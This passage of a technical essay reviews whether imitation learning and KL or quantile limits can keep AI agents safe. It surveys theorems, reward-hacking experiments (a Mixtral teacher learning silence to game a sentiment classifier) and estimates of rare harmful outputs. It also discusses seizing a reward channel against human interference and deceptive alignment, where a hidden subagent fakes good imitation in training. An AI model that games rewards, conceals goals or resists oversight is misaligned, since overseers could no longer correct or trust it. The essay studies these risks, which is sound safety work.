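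The theorem doesn't show that a 10-nat budget is unsafe. Ten nats is 14.4 bits, less than two characters of ordinary code. If Δ were 100 characters, or 800 bits, the policy in the proof would use 555 nats. But it diverges this much only once, and developers often think in terms of divergence per step or per run. If a company limited only the average, to 0.1 nats per thread at 1,000 threads a day, the optimizer could accumulate 555 nats of unused divergence in under six days.

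The theorem would hold equally for a harmless U, so whether a high score is harmful needs a separate argument. Cohen and colleagues have in mind a system that gets reward through a channel it could seize, so the surest way to a near-maximal total is to take control of the channel and keep people from interfering. They also cite several arguments that extreme optimization of an incomplete objective tends to end badly.

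### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real language model, Mixtral, which Mistral AI released in 2023. Their agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and the unmodified Mixtral model, which was also the base policy, wrote the student's. After each student reply, a small classifier rated how positive the reply sounded from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

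A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune. Once the agent found a rewarding strategy, it ignored the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped it from learning anything. The team instead built a policy that could not exceed a total budget for the episode, and raised that budget gradually during training. They ran three experiments with a final budget of 20 nats and four with 10. They discarded one of the four because its agent learned to get much less reward than the others.

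With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and the classifier scored each empty reply a neutral 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fit more empty replies, and therefore more rewards, into the episode. It used most of its budget in the first few turns, because once the transcript showed a silent exchange, the base model also predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the teacher couldn't guarantee silence, but it used nearly all its budget trying to establish it, with moderate success.

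The team then retrained the agents on episodes twice as long with the same total divergence budget, which halved the budget per token. Empty replies remained about as frequent with a total budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. A low divergence per token is therefore poor evidence that a policy still behaves like its base.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the teacher that had moved less from the base model.

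| Comparison | Share judged better | Share judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 20-nat agent | 88.7% for the base model | 96.0% for the base model |
| Base model against 10-nat agent | 84.7% for the base model | 71.0% for the base model |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 82.3% for the 10-nat agent | 85.7% for the 10-nat agent |

The experiment shows an optimizer using a small budget to push a language model into a simple pattern. It does not confirm the theorem's claim that near-optimal plans are themselves simple. Silence was probably optimal here, but it would be a simple behavior under any reward. No unprecedented event triggered the change, and Mixtral is not an explicit Bayesian imitator.

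It is also hard to tell how much of the result comes from imperfect imitation, since 10 nats is a generous allowance even with a perfect imitator. An agent can stay within 10 nats of the base model while producing, in every conversation, a pattern that appears in only one of about 22,000 (e¹⁰) base-model conversations. Cohen and colleagues argue that people in real teaching conversations would respond to lines such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence less often than that. If so, the agent was more than 10 nats from the human data while staying within 10 nats of the model. Their claim seems likely, but it is a guess about human conversations, not a measurement.

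### A base policy that never exceeds the demonstrator

The composition rule suggests looking for an imitator with C = 1. The pessimistic Bayesian imitator has this property whenever the demonstrator's true policy is in its top set, because it gives each action the lowest probability that any candidate in that set gives it. Calling this imitator β_α, we have β_α(x) ≤ τ(x) for every sequence of actions x, so

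$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta_\alpha)=\mathbb E_{\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\beta_\alpha(x)}\Big]\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\tau(x)}\Big]=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau).$$

Any policy within the budget of the pessimistic imitator is therefore within the same budget of the demonstrator. With any finite budget, the optimizer can't do anything the demonstrator would never do. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". As before, the whole guarantee fails with probability up to α/w, where w is the prior weight of the truth.

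The drawback is that the imitator's probabilities may add up to less than 1. If a share θ is missing at some step, a policy that always acts must diverge from the imitator by at least log(1/(1 − θ)) nats there, even if it pursues no reward. For θ = 0.3 that is 0.36 nats, or 36 nats over 100 such steps. If the candidates disagree completely, no such policy has a finite divergence. The optimizer must therefore be free not to act, and ideally it asks the demonstrator instead. Cohen and colleagues find it encouraging that the imitator's query probability provably goes to zero. But that theorem concerns an imitator that queries with all the missing probability. An optimizer might use part of its allowed divergence to query less often, so a bound on its number of queries seems to need a separate proof.

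Nobody knows how to compute a faithful approximation of this imitator at scale. An ensemble of models might be a start, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant hypothesis. Even a perfect approximation would only restore the situation in the first table, where 10 nats can raise an event's probability from one in a billion to about one half.

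Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use the argument about modified programs to the designer's advantage. Their agent maximizes expected reward under a similar universal prior, without having to stay near an imitator. The prior allows rewards as low as −L, although the true rewards always lie between 0 and 1. A trusted mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or below.

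For any simple event E that has never happened, the prior contains programs in which every reward from E onward is −L, and past data can't rule them out. If L is large enough, these programs lower the predicted value of causing E below −1. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L ≥ 2^(K(E)+C₀), for some constant C₀ that doesn't depend on E, the agent never causes E before a mentor does. The agent also follows a mentor at random moments, less and less often. In the long run, it performs about as well as the best mentor at nearly all steps.

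The protection may again require a very large number of deferrals. The expected number of steps at which the agent defers for safety is at most L·log(1/w)/(1 − γ), where w is now the prior weight of the true environment and γ is the discount factor. If K(E) + C₀ is only 30 bits, w is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the bound is about 490 billion steps, or 13,500 years at 100,000 steps a day. The agent is also incomputable, and it avoids good novelties along with bad ones. Ebtekar and Cohen add that it might build a successor that lacks the same restraint and that a mentor might be unable to stop.

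### Rewards with heavy tails

A budget can also fail if errors in the reward are occasionally enormous. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) split the reward U into the true value V and an error X. They call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than every decaying exponential in t. They prove that if the base policy's reward is heavy-tailed, then for any target reward and any positive KL limit, some policy reaches that expected reward while its KL divergence from the base policy stays within the limit.

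The construction raises the probability of a reward above t to c/t, which adds about c to the average reward. Suppose the base policy's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and take c = 100 and t = one million. The new policy gets a reward above t in one run out of 10,000, and its KL divergence from the base policy is only 0.0031 nats. If the base policy's probability of exceeding t were e^(−t), the divergence would be about 100 nats.

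When the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is not, the measured reward can go to infinity while the true value ends up no better than the base policy's. If both are light-tailed and independent, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the true value grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption probably fails in practice.

They tested two open reward models on random text, and also tested the larger one on replies sampled from a language model. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for text that the larger model would rate very highly. Using the best text they found in 1% of replies would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Current reward models may therefore be safe from this failure, and a bounded reward rules it out. But the rating model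 that rewarded leaks had a maximum reward of 1, so bounding the reward does not make a KL penalty safe.

### Penalizing large ratios

A KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's and the base policy's probabilities. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) adds a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the ratio itself. For rewards between 0 and R, the best policy under the KL penalty alone can make a reply up to about e^(R/λ) times as probable as the base policy does. With both penalties, the factor is at most about 1 + R/λ. In the example with λ = 0.05, the flawed reward raises the leak rate from one in a billion to 33% under KL alone, but only to about 18 in a billion with both penalties.

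Bounding the chi-squared divergence also limits the damage from heavy tails. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy with a chi-squared divergence of D from the base can change the average reward by at most the square root of the product of D and the reward's variance. The policy with a KL divergence of 0.0031 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 10 billion.

Huang and colleagues apply the idea to Direct Preference Optimization, a common method for training a language model on pairs of replies that people have ranked. Their version changes one line, replacing the logarithm of the probability ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm. They prove that, with enough ranked pairs, the trained model earns nearly as much reward as any policy that the data cover well. The number of pairs needed grows with that policy's average ratio to the base. The theorem assumes that the model can represent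 the best regularized policy and that people's rankings follow a particular statistical model. Because it bounds average reward, it is less useful for rare events than the limit on the ratio.

*Quantilizers* enforce such a limit directly. Jessica Taylor proposed them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *New paper* (2015) summarizes the idea. A 0.01-quantilizer ranks the base policy's actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top 1%, weighted by the base policy's probabilities. A q-quantilizer multiplies the probability of every action above its cutoff by 1/q and drops those below it, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely. The expected value of any non-negative cost function is therefore at most 1/q times its expected value under the base policy.

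If the base policy leaks once in a billion runs, a 0.01-quantilizer that chooses among whole runs leaks at most once in ten million. Its KL divergence from the base policy is at most log 100, or 4.6 nats. An optimizer constrained only to stay within 4.6 nats of the base policy could leak in 25% of runs.

Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal in a certain sense, and *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when this holds. Suppose the stated reward leaves out something the designer cares about, which the demonstrations handle well enough on average. If the omitted part can do unlimited harm but only limited good, a quantilizer has the best worst-case guarantee. If it can do unlimited good but only limited harm, either pure imitation or pure optimization has a better guarantee than a quantilizer. If both the harm and the good are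 unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards, training networks on the best-scoring human demonstrations. The quantilizers achieved more of the true goal than reinforcement learning on the misleading reward did. The 0.01-quantilizer also did much better than plain imitation on Hopper, a one-legged robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on Mountain Car and Video Pinball. Video Pinball was the only task where the theory gave a guarantee, and that guarantee covers an exact quantilizer, which a network trained on selected demonstrations only approximates.

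Limits on the ratio don't avoid the problem with Bayesian imitators. The proof about unprecedented events bounds the ratio for every sequence of actions by 2^Δ, so a quantilizer with q = 2^(−Δ) that uses such an imitator as its base would also score above v. The limit also has to hold for whole runs, because a quantilizer that chose from the top half at each of 100 steps could make a run 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to problems with many steps and finitely many states, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

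The same limit applies to good replies. If the base policy would produce an excellent reply once in a million attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer will produce it at most once in 10,000. With q at one in a million, it might produce the reply every time, but the limit on leaks then rises to one in a thousand. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects that limiting optimization would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. It is more favorable to shortening the system's planning horizon, and cites experiments in which language-model agents trained this way, with feedback on whether each step deserved approval, avoided multi-step reward hacking.

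## Do the theorems carry over to trained neural networks?

The guarantees for log-loss cloning assume that the learner finds the best-fitting policy in a class of limited size, and that its training data come from independent runs. The guarantees for the pessimistic imitator assume an exact posterior and access to every candidate with appreciable posterior probability. Training a network by gradient descent produces one set of weights, with no proof that it fits best and no list of the other candidates. Developers can approximate or measure some of what the theorems require, but so far not nearly accurately enough to guard against rare catastrophes.

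### Counting policies

Suppose the email program is a network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each. The parameters have 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so log|Π| is about 11.1 billion. With a billion recorded runs, the log-loss theorem gives

$$d\le\frac{2\times 11.1\ \text{billion}}{1\ \text{billion}}\approx 22,$$

although squared Hellinger distance never exceeds 2. The company would need 11 billion runs, or 30,000 years of email at 1,000 runs a day, before the bound ruled out anything at all.

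The count is so large partly because it includes networks that have merely memorized the records. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) points out that some settings of a flexible network fit the training data and get new cases right, while others fit equally well but get new cases wrong. If nearly every recorded history is unique, the exact maximum-likelihood policy gives each recorded action a probability close to 1, even where the employee in effect chose at random. Developers therefore don't want the exact maximum, and rely on training to stop at a policy that generalizes. The counting argument doesn't account for how training does this.

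One remedy is to replace the count with a description length. Before seeing any data, the company fixes a code for policies and gives a policy with an L-bit code a prior weight of 2^(−L). Repeating the earlier proof with these weights gives

$$d\le\frac{2\,(L\log 2+\log(1/\delta))}{n}$$

for any trained policy that fits the records at least as well as the employee's own policy would. To bring d down to 0.01 with a billion runs, the network's two gigabytes would have to compress to about 900 kilobytes. This version doesn't need the employee's policy to be in the class. But a network that can't represent the employee will usually fail the condition on fit once there are enough records, and the company can't check the condition, because nobody can compute how well a person's own policy would fit.

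### Generalization bounds for language models

Compression has also produced the first informative bounds for language models. For m independent samples, a loss that varies within a range Δ, and a model h with prior weight P(h), the standard bound is

$$\text{true loss}\le\text{training loss}+\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/P(h))+\log(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Researchers call such a bound *vacuous* if random guessing would do as well. The log loss has no upper limit, so Lotfi and colleagues mix the model's predictions with a small share of uniform guessing, which makes Δ finite. They treat whole documents as the samples and draw them at random, which makes the samples independent. A company could likewise draw threads at random from its archive, but the guarantee would then apply to another thread drawn the same way, not to next year's mail.

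A document is the closest counterpart to a run, but training sets contain too few documents. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) note in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* that modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. An informative document-level bound requires compressing the model by a factor of more than 100, which severely degrades its performance.

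Counting tokens instead of documents as data points makes the bounds much tighter. Tokens depend on one another, but the gap between each token's loss and its expected loss, given the text before it, averages zero. Sums of these gaps therefore stay small, much as sums of independent errors do. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) uses this argument to show that a 2-bit version of LLaMA2-7B has a loss of at most 4.28 bits per token, where random guessing would give 14.97. The bound for the 70-billion-parameter version is weaker, at 6.39 bits, because that model takes more bits to describe.

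These token-level bounds average over contexts that appear in the data and redraw only the next token, so they don't cover the unfamiliar situations an imitator reaches after its first mistake. They also apply to the compressed model rather than the original. In a separate experiment, Lotfi and colleagues found that as compression increases, a network forgets random sequences much sooner than patterned ones. An employee's special rule about one customer is probably more like a random sequence than a pattern, so compression may remove the exceptions that prevent a disaster.

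Finzi and colleagues prove a tighter bound of the same kind. In their typical example, with 3 bits per parameter, 20 training tokens per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000, the bound adds about 1.8 nats per token to a training loss of about 2, while random guessing would give a loss of 11. Even if the training loss equaled the employee's entropy, a gap of 1.8 nats per token would allow a forward KL of 900 nats over a 500-token reply, whereas limiting leaks to one in a million requires a forward KL of about a millionth of a nat.

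The uniform guessing is also a safety problem. In the same example, the certified model picks a token uniformly at random about a tenth of the time, so every token, including one that begins a dangerous command, has a probability of at least two in a million at every step.

The bounds improve with scale. Finzi and colleagues estimate that the information stored in a model grows more slowly than its training data, and that the generalization gap eventually shrinks as about D^(−0.185), where D is the number of training tokens. At that rate, cutting the gap by a factor of a million would take about 10³² times as much data. They speculate that a better treatment of the unbounded loss might remove a square root, which would reduce this to about 10¹⁶ times as much.

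Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) write in *Bound to Disagree* that most bounds are still vacuous for medium-to-large networks or apply only to a modified model. Their method leaves the network unchanged. They train a simpler surrogate that has a good bound, then measure how often the two models disagree on fresh examples. Adding the rate of disagreement to the surrogate's bound gives a bound on the network's error. The method worked well on image and text classification. But the rule of three applies to disagreement too, so if the two models never disagree on 10,000 fresh examples, the true rate of disagreement could still be 3 in 10,000.

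### What a test on new records can measure

The company can avoid counting policies by setting some runs aside and testing the finished program on them. The average log loss on these runs estimates the employee's entropy plus the forward KL, but doesn't show how much comes from each. The entropy of a choice among discrete actions can't be negative, so the loss is an upper limit on the forward KL, though usually a very loose one. If the program's loss is 1 nat per token, its forward KL over a 500-token reply could be anywhere from 0 to 500 nats. Even knowing the employee's entropy to within 1% could leave an uncertainty of several nats.

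Comparing two programs is easier because the entropy cancels. If a new program's loss is 10 nats per run lower than the old one's, the old program was at least 10 nats from the employee. But safety requires an upper limit on that distance. Scaling laws estimate the entropy as the constant that the loss approaches when models and training data grow without limit. This constant is an extrapolation, though, and it would include anything that even the largest models of that type fail to learn.

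Rare faults change the average loss too little to detect in any case. A program that copies the employee perfectly except for a leak in one run out of 10,000 has a forward KL of 0.0001 nats per run. If the loss of individual runs has a standard deviation of 20 nats, the company would need 40 billion test runs to reduce the standard error to 0.0001 nats. Reverse KL is even harder to measure because it requires the probability that the employee would write each of the program's outputs.

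### Estimating the imitator's rare outputs

A developer can see the network's probabilities but not the employee's, and can therefore try to estimate how often the program would cause a given disaster without first measuring how far its distribution is from the employee's. The main tool is *importance sampling*. The developer samples from an altered distribution in which the disaster is common, then weights each sample by its original probability divided by its altered one.

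Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried this on transformers with one to four layers. They estimated how often a random input would make a particular token the network's top choice. The true probabilities, which they calculated from about 4 billion samples, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the network. Importance sampling, which searches for inputs that trigger the token, did best.

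A second method estimates the probability without finding any such input. It splits the network's internal activations into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent, so that n samples yield n² combinations. It was less accurate, but Wu and Hilton consider this approach promising because searching for an input can be infeasible. For example, if a network computed a cryptographic hash of its input, it would be infeasible to find an input that produces a chosen output, but easy to estimate the probability of that output by treating the hash as random.

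Parulekar and Liu (2026) later tested both approaches on the same networks in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They report that for the rarest tokens, the searches often found nothing and gave an estimate of zero, while the independence method systematically overestimated the probability. Their own method moves toward the rare event in stages and multiplies the probabilities of the stages. It was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. They suggest that auditors checking for catastrophic risks may prefer the method that overestimates.

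These experiments all used single tokens and artificial inputs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a chat model gives a harmful answer to a given request. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its activations, sample answers from it, and reweight them to estimate the original model's probability of harm. With 500 samples they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Ordinary tests miss such risks. Llama-3.1-8B's single default answer was harmful for 1.6% of 313 dangerous requests, but when it was sampled 10,000 times per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Innocent rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one email is a poor guide to the risk for the next.

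In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use test requests to forecast bad behavior across a whole deployment. They measure the probability of bad behavior for each test request and extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. The method assumes that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution, which would fail if a fraudster adapted to the program.

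For the email program, such estimates could be more useful than a distance bound, because they don't require knowing the employee's leak rate. But someone has to specify the disaster first, and the estimates aren't bounds, since an estimate of zero may only mean that the search failed.

### Do networks predict like Bayesians?

The theorems about Bayesian imitators would be more relevant if trained networks behaved like Bayesian predictors. A network trained on the records of many employees might do so within a single prompt. Its weights would encode what employees are generally like, and the prompt would supply evidence about the particular employee being imitated.

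Small transformers can come very close to this ideal. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained them on sequences from random sources and computed the predictions of a Bayesian who knew the family of sources. In the simplest case, they trained one network only on coins that land heads 20% or 80% of the time, and another on coins with every possible bias. On coins of the first kind, the first network's total loss over 256 tosses was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The difference between the two corresponding Bayesians was 2.290 bits.

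Harder sources required larger networks. When each of 16 symbols encoded a pair of independent parts and the code changed with every sequence, two-layer networks did slightly worse than a Bayesian predictor that ignored the hidden structure. Eight-layer networks with more training nearly matched the fully informed Bayesian predictor. The largest networks came within 0.01 bits per token of that predictor, but even a gap of 0.005 bits per token would add up to 1.7 nats over 500 tokens.

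Feder and Urbanke also tested networks on sources outside the training family, which they made by scrambling the symbols. After 1,024 tokens, the Bayesian predictor still lost 2.299 bits per token more than a predictor that knew the source, and the network lost 2.309 more. So the network shared the Bayesian predictor's failure under misspecification, where more evidence does not correct a false assumption. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) summarizes similar work by Reuter and colleagues, in which transformers trained for the purpose often matched or approached standard Bayesian methods, including on data unlike their training data.

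General-purpose language models did less well in tests reported in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024). Suppose a model is given 50 of the employee's refund decisions, whose order doesn't matter, and predicts the next one. If it instead generates 50 more decisions before predicting, its predictions, averaged over many such runs, should match the original one, because the generated decisions contain no new evidence. This is the *martingale property*. In synthetic experiments with models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the property held when the generated sequences were short, but the predictions drifted over longer ones.

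Falck and colleagues conclude that these models don't learn from a prompt in a Bayesian way, but the evidence seems to support a narrower claim. A Bayesian who had learned from ordinary text might expect rates to change over time, and would then fail the test without being inconsistent. The models are also several generations old. Still, the result shows that predicting text well doesn't by itself produce the kind of posterior that the theorems use.

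### Ensembles in place of the top set

Even a perfectly Bayesian network would output only the average of its candidates' predictions. If it assigns a 50% probability to a refund, this could be because the employee decides such cases at random or because two candidates disagree completely. The pessimistic imitator should act in the first case and query in the second.

In principle, the invented decisions could separate these cases. If the network is sure that the employee decides at random, every long invented record will contain about 50% refunds. If two candidates disagree, each record will be all refunds or all refusals. Falck and colleagues explain that this works when the martingale property holds, but the language models drifted on long records. Sampling also finds only candidates with substantial weight. A candidate with a weight of one in 100 million would appear in about one invented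 record in 100 million.

A more common idea is to train several networks from different random starting weights and query when they disagree. Cohen and colleagues worry that such an ensemble may miss important *modes* of the posterior, meaning whole groups of plausible policies. Even if ten networks were independent draws from the posterior, there would be a 90% chance that none came from a group with 1% of the weight. Including a policy of weight α with 95% confidence would take about 3/α networks, or 300 million for an α of 10⁻⁸. Networks that share their data, design and training method may also share a mistake. If all ten learned to classify any message with the bank's logo as genuine, they would all classify a forged one as genuine and send no query.

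The pessimistic guarantee can hold without the true policy in the ensemble, as long as, for each action, at least one member gives that action no more probability than the employee would. But standard language models give every token some positive probability, so no ensemble of them meets this condition for something the employee would never write. A hard filter could set some probabilities to zero, but someone would have to decide in advance what to exclude. Cohen and colleagues write that they lacked the tools to test the querying imitator as a base policy.

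### A design target or the wrong theory?

One can read the theorems as a design target. On this view, networks already approximate Bayesian prediction when training rewards it, and engineers can work on the missing parts, such as finding competing hypotheses and querying when they conflict. Feder and Urbanke's results support this reading, since Bayesian theory predicted both their networks' successes and their failures. Cohen and colleagues cite an argument by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that networks generalize well because they approximate a preference for short programs. Their Mixtral experiment was partly meant to check this argument.

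On a skeptical reading, networks work for reasons these theorems don't describe. A network can perform well when the counting bound is 22, and Foster and colleagues' walking robot did well on a task where their theorem gave no bound. If good imitation doesn't depend on the theorems' premises, then violating them is weak evidence of danger, and approximately satisfying them is also weak evidence of safety, particularly for events too rare to show up in tests.

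The skeptical reading seems right about most of the positive guarantees for today's networks, but it applies less to the negative results. Theorems about how a Solomonoff mixture behaves in unprecedented situations matter only to the extent that networks resemble one, but limits that hold for every learning algorithm, such as the one on what clean records can show about rare leaks, apply to networks regardless.

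## What an exact match would still leave open

If the problems with data, representation and training were all solved and the email program's distribution over runs exactly matched the employee's, the distance between the two distributions would be zero by any measure. Every event in a run would be equally likely whether the program or the employee acted. The program's safety would still depend on how often the employee would cause harm, how many runs the program performs, and whether it works under the same conditions as the employee.

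### The same rate over many more runs

If the employee leaks a thread once in a billion runs, so does the program. Over N independent runs, the chance of at least one leak is

$$1-(1-10^{-9})^N\approx 1-e^{-N/10^9}.$$

An employee who answers 50 threads a day, 250 days a year, for 40 years handles 500,000 threads. The chance of a leak in that career is one in 2,000. For a program that matches the employee exactly, the chance over a billion runs is 63%. A vendor whose program answers 1,000 threads a day at each of 10,000 companies reaches a billion runs in 100 days, and after a year the chance of a leak is 97%. To keep the chance below 1% over a billion runs, the employee's own rate would have to be about one in 100 billion.

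Two thousand people would together run the same 63% risk over their careers, so imitation adds nothing to the risk per thread. But copying a program is much easier than hiring 2,000 people. One incident per 100 days across 10,000 companies would be an excellent record for leaked threads, but not for a disaster from which nobody recovers.

A match on single runs also leaves open whether copies fail together. Suppose the demonstrator is a pool of 1,000 employees, one of whom would fall for a certain forged invoice, and a fraudster sends that invoice to 1,000 companies that use the program. Each copy matches the pool exactly if it acts as an employee drawn at random, whether or not the copies draw separately. If they do, one company is defrauded on average. If all copies share a random seed, they draw the same employee, so there is a one in 1,000 chance that every company is defrauded, and otherwise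 none is.

Attackers can exploit restarts too. If a fraudulent message fools the employee one time in 1,000, the employee will probably become suspicious after a few attempts. A program that starts each thread afresh responds to every attempt as the employee would to the first, so an attacker who tries 3,000 times has a 95% chance of fooling it at least once.

### Situations the demonstrator never faced

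Exactly matching the demonstrator's distribution over runs determines the imitator's policy only after histories that can occur in the demonstrator's runs. After any other history, the imitator could do anything and the distance between the two distributions would still be zero.

Sometimes there is a fact about what the employee would do, but nobody has observed it. The employee might never have received a bomb threat. In other cases there may be no such fact. Nobody can say what the employee would write after answering email for 300 years without sleep, although a program could easily reach an equivalent number of steps. Developers could aim for what a rested employee with unlimited time would write, or for what the employee would write after living through those 300 years, but they can't use the records to choose between these targets.

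In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth warns that running a digital copy of a person 10,000 times faster than its surroundings, so that it experiences 27 years in a day, might drive it insane. Wyeth also expects a copy made only once to drift away from the original unless it keeps studying that person. One commenter expected a fast copy's values to diverge quickly, because the commenter's own values had changed in ten years. Wyeth replied that people usually endorse such changes. Even if the original would approve of the changes, the copy would no longer match the original as recorded.

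Just telling the program that it is a program puts it in an unfamiliar situation, since no employee has ever truthfully been told this. If the employee is careful partly because they fear dismissal, the records don't show what they would do without that fear.

People also learn on the job. *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* argues that a network with frozen weights cannot imitate months of such learning, because its temporary activations would have to substitute for lasting changes in a brain. In the discussion, the post's author imagines a language model trained on data without any linear algebra, then given textbooks on the subject in its prompt. He or she predicts that the model would fail at hard questions that go beyond the textbooks, because it would have to make sense of the unfamiliar concepts again for every new token, within a fixed number of layers. A commenter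 answered that the model could write itself explanations that its early layers could easily use. Nobody had run the experiment. If the author is right, an imitator could match an employee's first week exactly and differ greatly by the sixth month. A developer could add a separate learning process, but if that process optimized for something other than imitation, such as customer ratings, the system would no longer be purely an imitator.

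### When the world treats a machine differently

An exact copy of the employee's policy gives the same distribution over runs only if nobody reacts to who is acting, which is the fairness assumption. Suppose the employee begins to forward a thread to an outsider once in 10 million runs, and a colleague at the next desk notices and stops 99% of these attempts. The employee then leaks once in a billion runs. If nobody watches the program, it leaks once in 10 million runs, 100 times as often, even though it takes every action with the same probability as the employee.

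A company may also give the program access to every customer account when the employee had access to only a few dozen, so the same mistake would do more damage. But the program may do less damage than the employee in other ways, because a company can more easily make a program wait for approval before every refund than make a person wait.

### Behavior and the process behind it

Two programs can produce the same distribution over runs in different ways. One might simulate the employee's thinking, while the other might pursue its own goal and answer as the employee would because that serves the goal, like the misleading candidates discussed earlier. This difference does not change the probability of any event that an exact match covers. For example, if the second program planned to forward every thread on March 3, and the covered runs included that day, its distribution would not match the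 employee's.

The process that produces a program's outputs matters once someone modifies the program. For example, two tiny networks can have identical outputs because both multiply their input by 1. One has a single weight of 1, and the other has two weights in sequence, 10 and 0.1. If a step of gradient descent lowers the single weight by 0.001, the first network multiplies by 0.999. In the second network, each weight changes in proportion to the other, so the same step turns 10 into 9.9999 and 0.1 into 0.09. The second network then multiplies by about 0.90, a change 100 times as large as the first network's.

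Further training can therefore make two programs behave differently even if they behaved identically before. By contrast, the exact optimum under a KL penalty and an exact quantilizer both depend only on the base policy's probabilities, not on how a program computes them.

Safety tests have a similar limit. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that a government institute tests a fixed model, so the results hold only until the next update. A system that keeps learning from its users has no fixed version to test.

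The same problem arises when the program is used in situations the records don't cover. A program that reasons as the employee does may well act sensibly there, but there is less reason to expect this of one that reaches the same answers through alien reasoning. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* accepts that less human-like motivations make it harder to ensure that an AI system generalizes safely to unfamiliar inputs.

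### Cohen and Hutter's argument

In a November 2025 paper in *AI Magazine*, Cohen and Hutter apply the idea of a match to human extinction, using an argument with three premises.

1. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate people well.
2. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
3. Very few people with such control would accept human extinction.

A system that took control and then caused or allowed extinction would be an extremely poor imitation of a person, so an advanced imitation learner would very likely not do this.

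The formal bounds mainly support the inference from good imitation to safety. If the imitator's distribution is close enough to a person's, events that are very rare for people stay rare for the imitator. The bounds support the premise that the imitation is good only under certain conditions, chiefly that the learner can represent the person. With realistic amounts of data, the closeness they guarantee is far too weak to show that an event like extinction would stay rare. The pessimistic imitator in Cohen and colleagues' *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* fits the argument best. If the demonstrator would never cause extinction, the total probability that this imitator causes it is at most α/w, however long it runs. But no theorem about imitation establishes what people would do with total control.

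### Objections about hidden goals

Most of the six objections that Cohen and Hutter answer challenge the first premise by describing how something inside the learner could take over its behavior. The strongest is probably *deceptive alignment*, which they adapt from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. Training might produce a network containing a "subagent", a part that has its own goal and understands it is in training. The subagent would let the network imitate people well so that training left its goal unchanged, and would act on that goal after deployment. Such a network would fit the records as well as one without a subagent.

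Cohen and Hutter note that the 2019 paper's examples concern reinforcement learning, not imitation, and give two reasons to doubt that its argument applies to imitators. The subagent would need to believe that it runs on a computer on Earth and that its choices will matter after the next update. But it has never observed its choices having such an effect, and to predict people well it only needs to understand a calculation that ends when the prediction is complete. A subagent with this simpler belief would therefore be just as useful.

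Their other reason is that the subagent could not protect itself from training. Some part of the network has to compute what a person would do, but during training the subagent only has to approve the result, which they say a rock could do. Training should therefore replace the subagent with a constant or use its weights for something more useful. The subagent also has no fine control over how training changes its weights, because its only real choice is whether to approve.

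These replies make deception less likely, but they don't give a probability. They leave open how much extra complexity the belief about Earth requires, the kind of quantity Christiano and Cohen could not agree on, and whether the subagent would be gone by the end of training. Cohen and Hutter write that the argument about self-protection is not a "knockdown argument", and that it becomes more complicated if the subagent shares weights with the part that imitates.

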